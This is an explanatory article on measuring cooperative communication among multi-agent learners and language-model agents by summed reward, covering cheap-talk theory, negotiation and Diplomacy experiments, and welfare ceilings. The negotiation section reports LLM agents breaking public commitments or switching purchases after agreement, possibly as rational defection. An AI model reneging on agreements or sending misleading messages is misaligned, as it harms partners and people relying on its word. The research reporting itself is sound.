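# Group welfare as a measure of cooperative communication among learning agents with mixed motives

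## Mixed motives, summed rewards and a channel for messages

Group welfare is the sum of the rewards that all the agents in a shared task collect. Researchers who work on groups of learning agents often use it to judge communication, by checking whether the sum is higher when the agents exchange messages than when they act in silence. The sum is fairly easy to interpret if all the agents have the same goal, but its meaning is much less clear when their interests partly conflict, as they often will among programs that act for different people.

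### Several agents, each with its own reward

In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called a reward. Reinforcement learning methods adjust the program by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action, or into a probability for each possible action. A language model can also serve as an agent. Its policy is then the model together with its prompt, and often the model itself does not change during the experiment.

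The usual formal model for several agents is the Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state once everybody has acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. Most work on conflicting interests uses the partially observable version, where no agent sees the full state and each gets its own private observation. Private observations mean that the agents have something to tell each other. Separate reward functions mean that an agent may do better by keeping quiet, or by sending something misleading. (An agent's "interests" are just its reward function. The word implies nothing about wants or feelings.)

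The simplest way to train such a group is to let each agent run an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations and reward, treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Agents trained this way are called independent learners, or "naive" learners in Du and colleagues' survey. The other agents are in fact changing during training too, so a response that earned a high reward early on may stop doing so later. Independent learners are still natural subjects for a study of mixed motives because nothing in their training rewards the group's total. If that total rises when they can exchange messages, the training objective did not directly cause the rise.

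### Between common interest and conflict

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, arrange games by how far the agents' payoffs move together. In games of pure common interest, anything that raises one agent's payoff raises every agent's, while in games of pure conflict it lowers the other agent's. Mixed-motive games are everything in between, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Most games are of this kind. Even among two-player games with two actions each, very few are pure conflict, and adding a third player nearly always rules it out, since two of the three can usually gain by working together against the other.

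The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a mixed-motive game. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) presents it as a joint enterprise in which Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort. Susan's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 (total 14) | 5, 8 (total 13) |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 (total 13) | 6, 6 (total 12) |

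Both have a common interest in getting 7 each rather than 6 each. Their interests conflict because each gains a point by slacking, whatever the other does. Slacking earns 8 instead of 7 if the other works hard, and 6 instead of 5 if the other slacks. So if both follow their own payoffs, they end up with 6 each.

That outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing only its own policy. The definition considers only one agent's change at a time, so an equilibrium can be bad for every agent, as it is here. Learning agents also don't necessarily reach an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, discusses impossibility results showing that learning rules in which each agent adapts without using the others' payoffs cannot be guaranteed to reach a Nash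 equilibrium in every game. Equilibrium is therefore a reference point for what self-interested agents could sustain, and a training run may produce a different outcome.

### Adding up the rewards

For tasks that last many steps, group welfare is

$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \sum_t \gamma^t \, r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the agents together. The index $i$ runs over the agents and $t$ over the time steps of an episode, which is one run of the task, and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at step 100 adds only about 0.37. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance events in the task and randomness in the policies. Researchers estimate it by running many episodes and taking the mean.

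Papers call the group's summed rewards collective return, collective reward or utilitarian welfare, and the discounting also varies. Du and colleagues define it as the undiscounted total of an episode's rewards. They found that all the mixed-motive methods in their survey treat this total as important, but that there was little consensus on other ways to measure cooperation.

The main alternatives combine the same individual rewards in other ways:

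- The average reward per agent, which ranks outcomes exactly as the sum does so long as the number of agents stays fixed.
- Nash welfare, the product of the agents' gains over some fallback outcome, which drops to zero if any agent gains nothing.
- The reward of the worst-off agent, whatever the others get.

These can disagree with the sum even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Susan works hard while Roberto slacks, the total is 13, one point above the equilibrium, but it doesn't show that Susan's share has dropped from 6 to 5.

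### What a channel could add

Cheap talk is communication that binds no one and has no direct effect on rewards. Garrido-Merchán describes it, for a neural network, as a second output that is not used in any reward term but becomes part of the other agents' observations at the next step. Messages can still have a large effect on rewards, but only by changing what a listener does.

*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviews 29 publications on such channels. The channels aim to address problems that include partial observation and changes in each agent's environment as the other agents learn. The review concludes that no one method is best for every task.

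The most obvious use of a channel is to share private observations. In Garrido-Merchán's smallest example, a sender sees whether the world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half, and a receiver must pick the matching action. Both earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without messages, the receiver guesses, each agent earns 0.5 on average, and $W$ is 1. With two symbols, the sender can use one for each state, so the receiver always matches and $W$ is 2. The agents can achieve the full gain because their payoffs are identical.

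Agents can also announce what they are about to do. Farrell and Rabin describe two people who want to eat together and have to choose among several restaurants. If Susan names one and thinks Roberto believes her, she now has a reason to go there, because that is where he will be. They call a message like this self-committing. A promise of high effort in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails the test: Susan does better by slacking even if Roberto believes her, and she would like him to believe her whatever she plans to do. So on the standard theory, cheap talk adds nothing to $W$ in a single round of that game. (People are a different matter. Farrell and Rabin note that experimental subjects often play as if each wanted to cooperate provided the other does, in which case they are not really playing the game in the table.)

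Many games have several equilibria, some better than others, and talk may help the agents settle on one. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. Cheap talk let the firms coordinate some of the time, but it could not produce complete coordination if the game involved even a small amount of conflict.

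Every game with cheap talk also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender emits noise unrelated to anything it has seen and the receiver ignores it. Neither can do better given what the other is doing, so a training run that ends with an unused channel may still have converged.

### How conflict limits what can pass

The classic result on conflict and talk comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model a sender knows something that a receiver does not, the sender transmits a message, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies, and that the information which can pass shrinks as the two agents' interests diverge. (The original proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to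 Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, supplied a corrected one, and the theorem stands.)

Vague messages can stay informative where exact ones can't. Suppose the truth is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. Each agent's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen action and the action it wants. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add 0.1 to them. The receiver would then subtract 0.1, the sender would add more, and exact reports would stop being informative.

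A report of "low" or "high" can be credible if the dividing line is at 0.3. The receiver responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender who sees 0.2 wants an action of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. The only exaggeration available, reporting "high", would therefore move the action too far. Using the general formula for this case, Garrido-Merchán calculates that a gap of 0.05 between the two agents' ideal actions allows at most three ranges, a gap of 0.1 allows two, and a gap of 0.25 or more leaves only babbling. A wider channel does not change these limits.

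This result assumes one sender and one receiver who both reason perfectly and interact once. It describes what self-interested agents could sustain in that setting, but real agents may reveal more or less.

### The experiment with and without messages

Since theory leaves this much open, researchers mostly just run the comparison. They take one task, train or run the agents on it with the channel and again without it, hold everything else as fixed as they can, and compare the two values of $W$. The value without messages is the no-channel baseline, and the quantity of interest is

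$$\Delta W = W_{\text{channel}} - W_{\text{no channel}}$$

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of language models play four two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for ten rounds at a time. The four models were fairly small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one condition, each model wrote a one-sentence message before every round, and both messages appeared before either model acted. In the other, the models saw only the game and the record of past play. The payoffs were identical. An agent could earn at most 5 points in a round, and messages raised the mean payoff by 0.404 to 1.036 points per agent per round, depending on the game. For a pair over ten rounds, this raised $W$ by roughly 8 to 21 points.

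*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) tests pairs of language models on a negotiation task where each model submits a claim on a limited supply. In the competitive condition, the pairs' joint efficiency rose from 18.0% without talk to 63.2% with it. About four in five silent rounds failed because the two claims together exceeded the supply. The silent baseline paired each model only with a copy of itself and was fairly small, with 32 rounds for each model in each condition, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be noise.

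The dispute is over what such a difference proves. Lorè and colleagues found that, without messages, two of their four models spent most of their games switching between the two actions round after round, even in a game where one action was better no matter what the partner did. With messages, the switching largely stopped and payoffs rose. This could be because the messages carried useful information, or because an extra line of text before each move was enough to stop the switching.

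Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, also point out that a channel gives a trained network extra capacity, which may help the agents learn even if they never use it to communicate. A small difference between the totals with and without a channel is also ambiguous, because the task limits how high the total can go. In one benchmark in *HiComm* (2026), a study of message protocols outside the mixed-motive setting, agents without messages already reached about 81% of the score of agents that could observe everything, so even an excellent protocol could add little.

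## The view that a rise in group welfare shows communication is helping

The simplest reading of a positive $\Delta W$ is that the channel is helping, because the group does better with it than without it. Many experimenters read their results this way, often without arguing for it. This reading is easier to defend than it might seem, given the worries about spare network capacity.

### Why a designer would look at the total

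Suppose a warehouse operator has to decide whether to give a fleet of robots a communication channel. $W$ measures how much reward the fleet collects with or without the channel. If the rewards reflect what the operator wants, $\Delta W$ is roughly what the channel is worth, before the cost of running it. How the gain comes about matters less. It might come from the extra capacity that a channel adds to each network, a possibility Lazaridou and Baroni raise. The operator would want to know this, since adding capacity directly might be cheaper, but the fleet with the channel would still be the better of the two.

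Experimenters can also use the total without working out what the messages mean, which is often hard when trained agents invent their own code. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which a sender sees two photographs, one of them marked as the target, and sends a single symbol to a receiver who must pick out the target. When researchers tested a trained pair on patches of random noise, the pair did nearly as well as it had on photographs, so the symbols probably tracked shallow visual features rather than categories like "dog" or "car". Scoring the messages by how well they matched object names would have measured the wrong thing, but the success rate was a valid measure whatever the symbols meant. In other experiments, agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending the conversation, whatever the turns contained. A reader of the transcripts could easily miss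 that, but any benefit from it would still show up in the rewards.

Totals also allow comparisons between very different protocols. In experiments from 2016 that Lazaridou and Baroni review, some agents exchanged continuous vectors (lists of real numbers) and others exchanged discrete symbols. Vectors, unlike symbols, let the training signal flow from one network into another, which in effect joins the agents into one large network. Team reward can be measured for both protocols, while no obvious measure of message quality applies to both. Agents that exchanged vectors consistently outperformed silent controls, but agents that exchanged symbols no longer did so consistently as the environments became more complex.

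### Games in which only the channel can carry a gain

The worry about capacity does not apply if silent agents could not do better whatever they learned. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) used such a game in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. A speaker sees an image of a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. A listener sees the symbol and a second, unrelated digit, and has to name the sum of the two digits. Both agents earn 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

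Without a message, the listener knows its own digit but not the speaker's, which is about equally likely to be any of ten. Its best guess is right one time in ten, so each agent earns 0.1 on average and $W$ is 0.2. A larger network or longer training can't raise that average, so any excess over 0.2 has to come from information in the symbol.

With a plain channel, none of 50 training runs got meaningfully past a reward of 0.1 per agent. The researchers then added two terms to the training objective, one to encourage positive signalling (messages depend on what the sender sees or does) and one to encourage positive listening (messages change what the receiver does). With both terms, all 50 runs succeeded and the average reward was 0.98 per agent, so $W$ was 1.96 out of a possible 2. An experimenter can conclude from $W$ alone that the messages helped, without decoding them.

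Their second game, Treasure Hunt, supports a slightly weaker version of the argument. One agent can see treasure in a set of tunnels but can never reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search for it. The best of 50 runs without communication finished with a reward of 13, so Eccles and colleagues counted any run above 13 as one in which the agents had learned to communicate. By that standard, 28% of runs succeeded with a plain channel and 94% with both extra terms. However, 13 is only the best result from those 50 runs, and agents with a better search strategy might beat it without communicating.

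The two agents have identical rewards in both games. The same reasoning applies to agents with mixed motives. If $W$ exceeds the maximum that silent agents could reach, information must have passed between the agents, but that maximum is usually unknown. Agents with partly conflicting interests also have less reason to use the channel because, as Eccles and colleagues note, signalling and listening can both make an agent easier to exploit.

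### Collective reward in social dilemmas

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied total reward to games with conflicting interests and drew the stronger conclusion that a group with a higher total had learned to cooperate better. They based this inference on the payoffs in two sequential social dilemmas, which are games of many steps where each agent gains in the short run by acting selfishly, but every agent gets more if they all cooperate. They trained groups of five agents on these games, and an agent earned 1 for each apple it collected. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so a greedy group strips the orchard.

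In Jaques and colleagues' communication experiment, each agent broadcast one symbol per step, and the others received it at the next step. When the agents learned to send symbols from ordinary reward alone, listeners' actions showed almost no relation to the symbols. The researchers therefore gave speakers an extra reward for influence, measured by how far a symbol shifted the listener's action probabilities from their average over the symbols the speaker might have sent. Listeners still learned to act from apple rewards alone, so the researchers expected them to respond only to symbols that helped them.

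| Set-up | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols, ordinary reward | 89 | 485 |
| Symbols, with extra reward for influencing others through them | 166 | 951 |
| No symbols, with extra reward for influencing others by moving | 190 | 1073 |

Collective reward nearly doubled between the first row and the second, but the agents in the second row had both a channel and a new reward, so the difference is not strictly $\Delta W$. This matters because the groups in the third row, which had no symbols, did better still in both games. In Cleanup, the agents in these groups communicated through their actions. One had learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view.

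In Harvest, too, a high collective reward did not always mean that the agents were cooperating. In some runs, one agent never learned to collect apples, and the collective reward was very high because four agents deplete the orchard more slowly than five. Jaques and colleagues discarded these runs. They also reported totals weighted by how equally the agents shared the reward, and the influence agents still scored higher.

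The influence reward has had a mixed record since then. Eccles and colleagues tried it in both of their games and found no significant improvement. In the digit game, none of the 50 runs with it succeeded. They suggest that a speaker can maximise its influence on a given listener with symbols unrelated to the digit it sees, in which case the reward gives it no reason to be informative. Researchers kept using the group's total as a measure for longer than they used the influence reward. Language models later made the basic experiment much easier to run, because they start with a shared language and an experimenter can test a plain channel without a special reward for using it.

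### A negotiation with and without talk

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, published in May 2026. Two language models buy from a shared supply, for instance 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold, at prices of 1, 1.5 and 3. Each model has a budget of 18, can buy at most two of the three resources, and has three private projects that turn resources into points. They order simultaneously, and if their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, the round is void and both score zero. A game lasts four rounds, and in the talk condition each model can send up to five messages before each purchase. Each model is prompted to maximise its own reward.

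The researchers controlled the amount of conflict with the ratio $M/C$. The pooled ceiling, $M$, is the highest total the pair could reach if they shared all their information and chose both purchases together. The ideal welfare, $C$, is the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the whole supply to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents can get their best result at once. At 0.5, the best joint plan is worth only half the ideal welfare.

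In one scenario, the first agent earns 9 points for every 3 stone. The second earns 9 points for every 3 stone and 1 wood, and can also earn 4 points from a project that uses 2 stone. Alone, each would buy 9 stone and earn 27 points, so $C$ is 54. But there are only 10 stone, so the round is void if both follow their own best plan. The best joint plan gives 9 stone to one agent and leaves the other to earn 2 points from gold, so $M$ is 29 and the ratio is 0.54.

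The study covered Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, none of which is a flagship model. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone on the first attempt when given full information, so failures are unlikely to come from an inability to do the calculations. In the results below, joint efficiency is the pair's total earnings divided by $M$. Each cell gives the figure without talk, then with it.

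| $M/C$ | Rounds within supply | Joint efficiency | Rounds at the joint maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.8% → 69.5% | 18.0% → 63.2% | 7.5% → 33.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.0% → 81.2% | 29.0% → 75.3% | 19% → 55% |
| 1.0 | 61.5% → 91.2% | 56.8% → 87.2% | 39.7% → 70.2% |

The relative gain is largest where agents' interests conflict most, but the gain is still substantial at 1.0, where their interests are fully compatible. These agents may still have several good plans to choose from, and some combinations of those plans require more than the supply.

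The silent baseline is small, with four games for each combination of model, ratio and whether the partner stayed the same between rounds, but talk raised joint efficiency in all 18 combinations, by 12 to 65 percentage points. The lack of silent games between different models is a more serious gap. With talk, the highest efficiency at a ratio of 0.5 was 79.8%, from a mixed pair, Sonnet with GPT-5 mini, but that pair's efficiency without talk is unknown. Two different models might clash less often than two copies that reason alike, in which case the gain from talk would be smaller.

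Without communication, these models also did well short of the best they could have done. In the stone scenario, if each agent had followed a simple rule of never taking more than half of any resource, the first would have earned 9 points and the second 13, for a total of 22 out of 29, or 76%, without any messages. The researchers conclude that communication is indispensable to success in their game. That seems too strong, although these models, with these prompts, clearly did much better with it.

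Pairs that talked still left a lot of reward unclaimed. The researchers attribute this to failures of grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. Across all 720 games with talk, including those with mixed pairs, purchases exceeded the supply in 15.7% of rounds. The researchers had other language models label each round. According to these labels, an agent had publicly committed to something and then done something else without warning in 41.7% of the rounds where purchases exceeded the supply, compared with 17.1% of rounds overall. In a check of 40 rounds, the labels for this behavior matched human judgement reasonably well. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a split recalculated its purchase from scratch without referring to its own proposal. Sometimes it switched to a more profitable purchase after its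 partner had agreed. The researchers mostly treat this as losing track of commitments, but acknowledge that they have not fully separated it from rational defection.

Other failures involved settling too early. Agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the joint maximum. In games where the projects did not change, pairs that stayed within the supply but missed the maximum repeated exactly the same purchases 29.2% of the time. When one agent began each round with no memory of earlier rounds, the rate of reaching the joint maximum fell by 6.3 points for GPT-5 mini pairs and 7.7 points for Qwen pairs, but did not fall for Sonnet pairs.

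More information fixed only part of this. When the researchers put both agents' projects in the prompt from the start, joint efficiency for Qwen paired with GPT-5 mini rose from 79.6% to 85.3%. But the pair reached the joint maximum no more often (52.9% of rounds before, 50.0% after) and broke commitments about as often as before. So talk can benefit a pair greatly even if its agreements are unreliable, and the gain in the total measures that benefit rather than how well the agents communicated.

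### More rounds of messages in Welfare Diplomacy

An earlier study varied how much the players talked as well as whether they talked at all. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) adapts the board game Diplomacy, in which seven powers negotiate and fight over territories called supply centres. Total scores in the standard game can't show whether talking helps, because they add up to the same number however much the players talk. In the adapted game, each player earns points every year equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years and has no winner. All seven players can do well if they disarm together, but a player with no army is easy to invade.

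Mukobi and colleagues had language models play all seven powers. They found that Nash welfare, the product of the players' scores, was lowest when the players could not send messages and tended to rise with the number of message rounds per turn. They describe this as an association, but because they set the number of rounds themselves, it is better evidence than a correlation across games in which players choose how much to talk. In those games, peaceful groups might talk more because they have more to talk about. The researchers also checked basic competence, including whether the models gave legal orders, and found it about the same without messages, so incompetent play alone doesn't explain the lower welfare.

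The support is modest, in part because each setting had only five games. In each message round, a model reasoned privately and listed its intended orders again before writing to the others, so adding message rounds also added private reasoning. A rise in Nash welfare does not guarantee a rise in $W$. If two players go from scores of 9 and 1 to scores of 4 and 4, the product rises from 9 to 16 while the sum falls from 10 to 8. When messages help players to disarm, a higher $W$ is the more likely explanation for a rise in Nash welfare, but the published result doesn't establish it.

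High welfare in these games also depended on who was playing. The researchers replaced one player with a program that played peacefully until the others had largely disarmed or three years had passed, then attacked. This single attacker profited at the others' expense. The language models kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after the invasions had begun.

### What the view needs to claim

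This evidence supports the claim that a particular group, on a particular task, collects more reward with the channel than without it. "The channel" here includes everything that comes with it, such as any extra capacity or extra time to think. The evidence doesn't show whether the content of the messages produced the gain, but experimenters can test this by scrambling them. The claim can also be true even if one party loses, and it does not extend to new partners, as the attacker in Welfare Diplomacy shows.

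The view also doesn't require the agents to be cooperative. Both agents get nothing from a void round in the negotiation game, so even two entirely selfish agents have good reason to talk if it stops them from asking for the same stone. They also need not share the gains fairly. In games that kept the same projects throughout, the agents could have taken turns getting the larger share, but the higher earner alternated across all four rounds in only 2.2% of games. Jaques and colleagues infer cooperation from a high total, which assumes that the game offers no other way to reach one. Their own discarded Harvest runs are a counterexample to that assumption.

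## The view that welfare must be read against what the task allows

On this view, $W$ and $\Delta W$ are weak evidence about communication until we know the highest total the task allows and how much of it the agents could have earned without communicating. A group that earns 4 points has done as well as possible if the task allows only 4, but has earned little of what was available if the task allows 50. The maximum without communication matters most, because agents need a channel only to earn more than that.

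### Four ceilings

Two of the ceilings appeared in the negotiation game. The ideal welfare, $C$, is the sum of each agent's own best possible reward. The pooled ceiling, $M$, is the most a single planner could earn for the group if it had everyone's observations and controlled every action.

The independent ceiling, $I$, is the highest total when each agent acts only on its own observations. The agents may agree on their policies before the episode starts, but they can't send messages during it. The equilibrium ceiling, $E$, is the highest total at a Nash equilibrium, and it can depend on whether the agents have a channel.

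*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example where the ideal is out of reach. Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a seafront road, worth 2. Congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the seafront. Each car does best with the motorway to itself, so $C$ is 12, but their highest possible total comes from one car on each road, so $M$ is 8. (The paper averages the payoffs instead of adding them, so its figures are 6 and 4.) No message can close this gap, because it comes from the payoffs and not from missing information.

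The ceilings come in a partly fixed order:

$$C \ge M \ge I \ge E_{\text{silent}}, \qquad M \ge E_{\text{talk}} \ge E_{\text{silent}}$$

Each step has a short proof:

- $C \ge M$, because under the planner's best plan no agent gets more than its own best possible reward.
- $M \ge I$, because the planner can copy any set of independent policies. It can also copy whatever agents do after talking, so $M \ge E_{\text{talk}}$.
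- $I \ge E_{\text{silent}}$, because a silent equilibrium is itself a set of independent policies.
- $E_{\text{talk}} \ge E_{\text{silent}}$, because every silent equilibrium survives when a channel opens. The agents can babble and ignore each other.

The order does not determine whether $I$ or $E_{\text{talk}}$ is larger. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between Susan and Roberto, $I$ is 14 and $E_{\text{talk}}$ is 12, but private information can make $E_{\text{talk}}$ the larger of the two.

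### When silence costs nothing

Suppose the agents choose once, at the same time, and all of them know the payoffs. Write $W(a)$ for the total at joint action $a$, and let agent $i$ play action $a_i$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i)$. Then

$$W(\pi) = \sum_{a} W(a) \prod_j \pi_j(a_j) = \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, W(a_i, \pi_{-i})$$

where $W(a_i, \pi_{-i})$ is the expected total when agent $i$ plays $a_i$ for certain and the others keep their mixed strategies. So $W$ is linear in each agent's own strategy, which Garrido-Merchán points out for individual payoffs and which carries over to their sum.

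The right-hand side is a weighted average, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Agent $i$ can therefore switch to the single action with the largest term without lowering $W$. If the agents make this switch one after another, they end at a single joint action whose total is at least as high as the $W$ they started with. The maximum of $W$ is therefore the largest total in the payoff table, and silent agents can reach it by agreeing beforehand to play that cell, so $I = M$ in these games.

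This relies on welfare being a sum. Suppose one agent's choice decides whether the payoffs are (4, 0) or (0, 4). The sum is 4 whatever the agent does. The product of the two expected payoffs is 0 for either choice, but 4 if the agent flips a coin, because each expected payoff is then 2.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012) scored learners that could not communicate against this maximum in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*. They ran five learning algorithms on the structurally distinct games with two agents and two actions in which each agent strictly ranks the four outcomes, and counted how often the final total came within 5% of the highest possible. Depending on the algorithm, 95% to 99% of runs reached that threshold when both agents preferred the same outcome, and 69% to 72% did when they preferred different ones. A communication channel could have added almost nothing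 in the runs that reached it. In the others, a channel might have helped the agents coordinate, but they had no private facts about the game's state to exchange.

The result extends to Markov games in which every agent sees the full state. If one planner chooses the joint action and receives the summed reward, the game becomes a single-agent decision problem. With finitely many states and actions, this problem has an optimal policy that assigns one joint action to each state (and each time step, if the episode has a fixed length). Because all the agents see the same state, each can use a copy of this policy to find the same joint action and play its own part in it.

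The agents need to hold the same copy of the joint plan. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the group as one planner preserves the best achievable value but leaves out how each agent chooses among several equally good joint actions. Agents that learn separately still have to make that choice.

### A prize behind one of two doors

Private observations can make the two ceilings differ. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and agent 2 opens one door. Agent 1 can only talk, and only if there is a channel. The table lists agent 1's payoff first.

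| Version | Right door | Wrong door | $C$ | $M$ | $I$ | $E_{\text{silent}}$ | $E_{\text{talk}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open: both see the prize | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden: only agent 1 sees it | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opposed: only agent 1 sees it | 0, 4 | 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the open version, agent 2 opens the right door and the pair earns 6. In the hidden version, if the agents can't talk, agent 2 is right half the time, so $I$ is 3. If they can talk, agent 1 can tell agent 2 which door is right, and it gains by being honest because it earns 2 when agent 2 is right. The equilibrium total then rises to 6, above the independent ceiling.

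In the opposed version, agent 1 earns 1 when agent 2 opens the wrong door. A planner would open the right door, for a total of 4. Without communication, agent 2 guesses, so the total is 4 or 1 with equal chance and averages 2.5.

Talk doesn't help here if both agents follow their own rewards. Let $q$ be the probability that agent 2 opens the right door. In equilibrium, $q$ is at least one half because agent 2 can always ignore the conversation and guess, and at most one half because agent 1 can always say things unrelated to where the prize is, which leaves agent 2 guessing. With $q = 0.5$, the total $4q + (1 - q)$ is 2.5, however long they talk. If agent 1 reported the door honestly, the total would rise to 4, but agent 1's own expected reward would fall from 0.5 to 0.

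Shared randomness can't substitute for the missing information. Suppose both agents see the same coin flip before they act, and the flip is unrelated to the prize. Whatever the coin shows, they then play some pair of independent policies, which earns at most $I$, so the average over heads and tails is also at most $I$. The same argument works for any random signal unrelated to what the agents observe, including one that differs between agents.

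The size of the gap depends on more than how much the agents know. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers each get a private signal about which of two doors hides a victim, and each signal is right 80% of the time. Each rescuer earns 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. They incur a penalty if they enter different doors.

A planner who sees both signals follows them when they agree and picks a door at random when they don't. This earns 6 per rescuer, so $M$ is 12. If each rescuer loses 2 when they split up, the best silent policy is for each to follow its own signal, and $I$ is 10.72. If each loses 20, the best silent policy is to ignore the signals and always enter the same door, and $I$ is 0, even though the signals are just as accurate. Silent agents that ignore what they see may therefore be playing as well as possible without a channel.

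### Above the independent ceiling, and below it

If $W$ is above $I$, information must have passed through the channel, meaning that the senders' messages depended on what they privately observed and the listeners acted on those messages. Messages unrelated to the senders' observations would have been only a shared random signal, which could not have raised the total above $I$.

Extra network capacity can't explain such a total, because $I$ already allows for policies of any size. It also allows for signalling through ordinary actions if the agents can see one another act. The proof applies to the true expected total, so an experimenter who runs a limited number of episodes needs a margin large enough to rule out luck.

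A total below $I$ does not show whether information passed between the agents. In the hidden version of the door game, agent 2 might learn agent 1's code backwards and open the wrong door every time. $W$ would then be 0 even though information passed perfectly.

Information can also raise the total a good deal and still leave it below $I$. Fackrell, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Value of Communication and Cooperation in a Two-Server Service System*, analyse two servers that each decide whether to be available for a job. Each server has its own probability of success, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Being available costs $c$, the better of the available servers does the job, and both servers earn 1 if it succeeds. Their formulas give these expected totals for two values of $c$:

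| | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both probabilities known, servers maximise the total ($M$) | 0.844 | 0.494 |
| Both probabilities known, best equilibrium | 0.792 | 0.190 |
| Own probability known, servers maximise the total ($I$) | 0.667 | 0.338 |
| Own probability known, equilibrium ($E_{\text{silent}}$) | 0.569 | 0.103 |

At a cost of 0.5, self-interested servers that know both probabilities beat the independent ceiling. At 0.9, knowing both nearly doubles their total, from 0.103 to 0.190, but silent servers that cared about the total would get 0.338. Someone who looked only at $I$ would miss the value of the information, and someone who looked only at the increase would miss that the servers' main problem is their incentives. (The model simply gives the servers the information. A server that had to report its own probability might understate it, so that the other would do the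 work.)

Fackrell and colleagues also show that a side payment fixes the incentive problem without any exchange of information. If each available server receives $c/2$ from the other, the silent equilibrium moves exactly to $I$.

The negotiation experiments in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* are harder to interpret because joint efficiency compares a pair's earnings with $M$, not $I$. The independent ceiling $I$ also depends on what the agents know when they agree on their policies. If they know which projects each of them will have, as in the stone scenario taken alone, they have no private information to share and $I$ equals $M$. $I$ is more useful when calculated for policies that must handle whatever projects come up.

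In the stone scenario, the rule of never taking more than half of any resource earned 76% of $M$, while pairs that talked averaged 63.2% across scenarios with the same level of conflict. If the rule does about as well in the other scenarios, $I$ is higher than what these models achieved by talking. Their totals alone would not then prove that any information had passed between them, although the transcripts might.

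### Scoring the gain

A normalised score places a result between the two ceilings:

$$S = \frac{W - I}{M - I}$$

A group scores 0 if its total equals $I$, the most it could earn in silence, and 1 if its total equals $M$, the most it could earn with full sharing. In the hidden version of the door game, a total of 4.5 scores 0.5 and a total of 2 scores −0.33. In the handwritten-digit game that Eccles and colleagues used, $I$ is 0.2 and $M$ is 2, so their trained pairs' total of 1.96 scores about 0.98.

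In the open version, $I$ and $M$ are both 6, so the score would require dividing by zero. It is rightly undefined, because there is no gap for a channel to fill. $\Delta W$ can still be positive. A silent pair that had trained badly might earn 4, and the same pair with a channel might earn 6, perhaps because the messages made learning easier. The gain of 2 would be real, but better training could have produced it without a channel.

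The score gets noisy when the gap $M - I$ is small. If the rescuers lose 2 each by splitting up, the gap is 1.28, and an error of 0.2 in the measured total changes the score by 0.16. If they lose 20 each, the same error changes it by less than 0.02.

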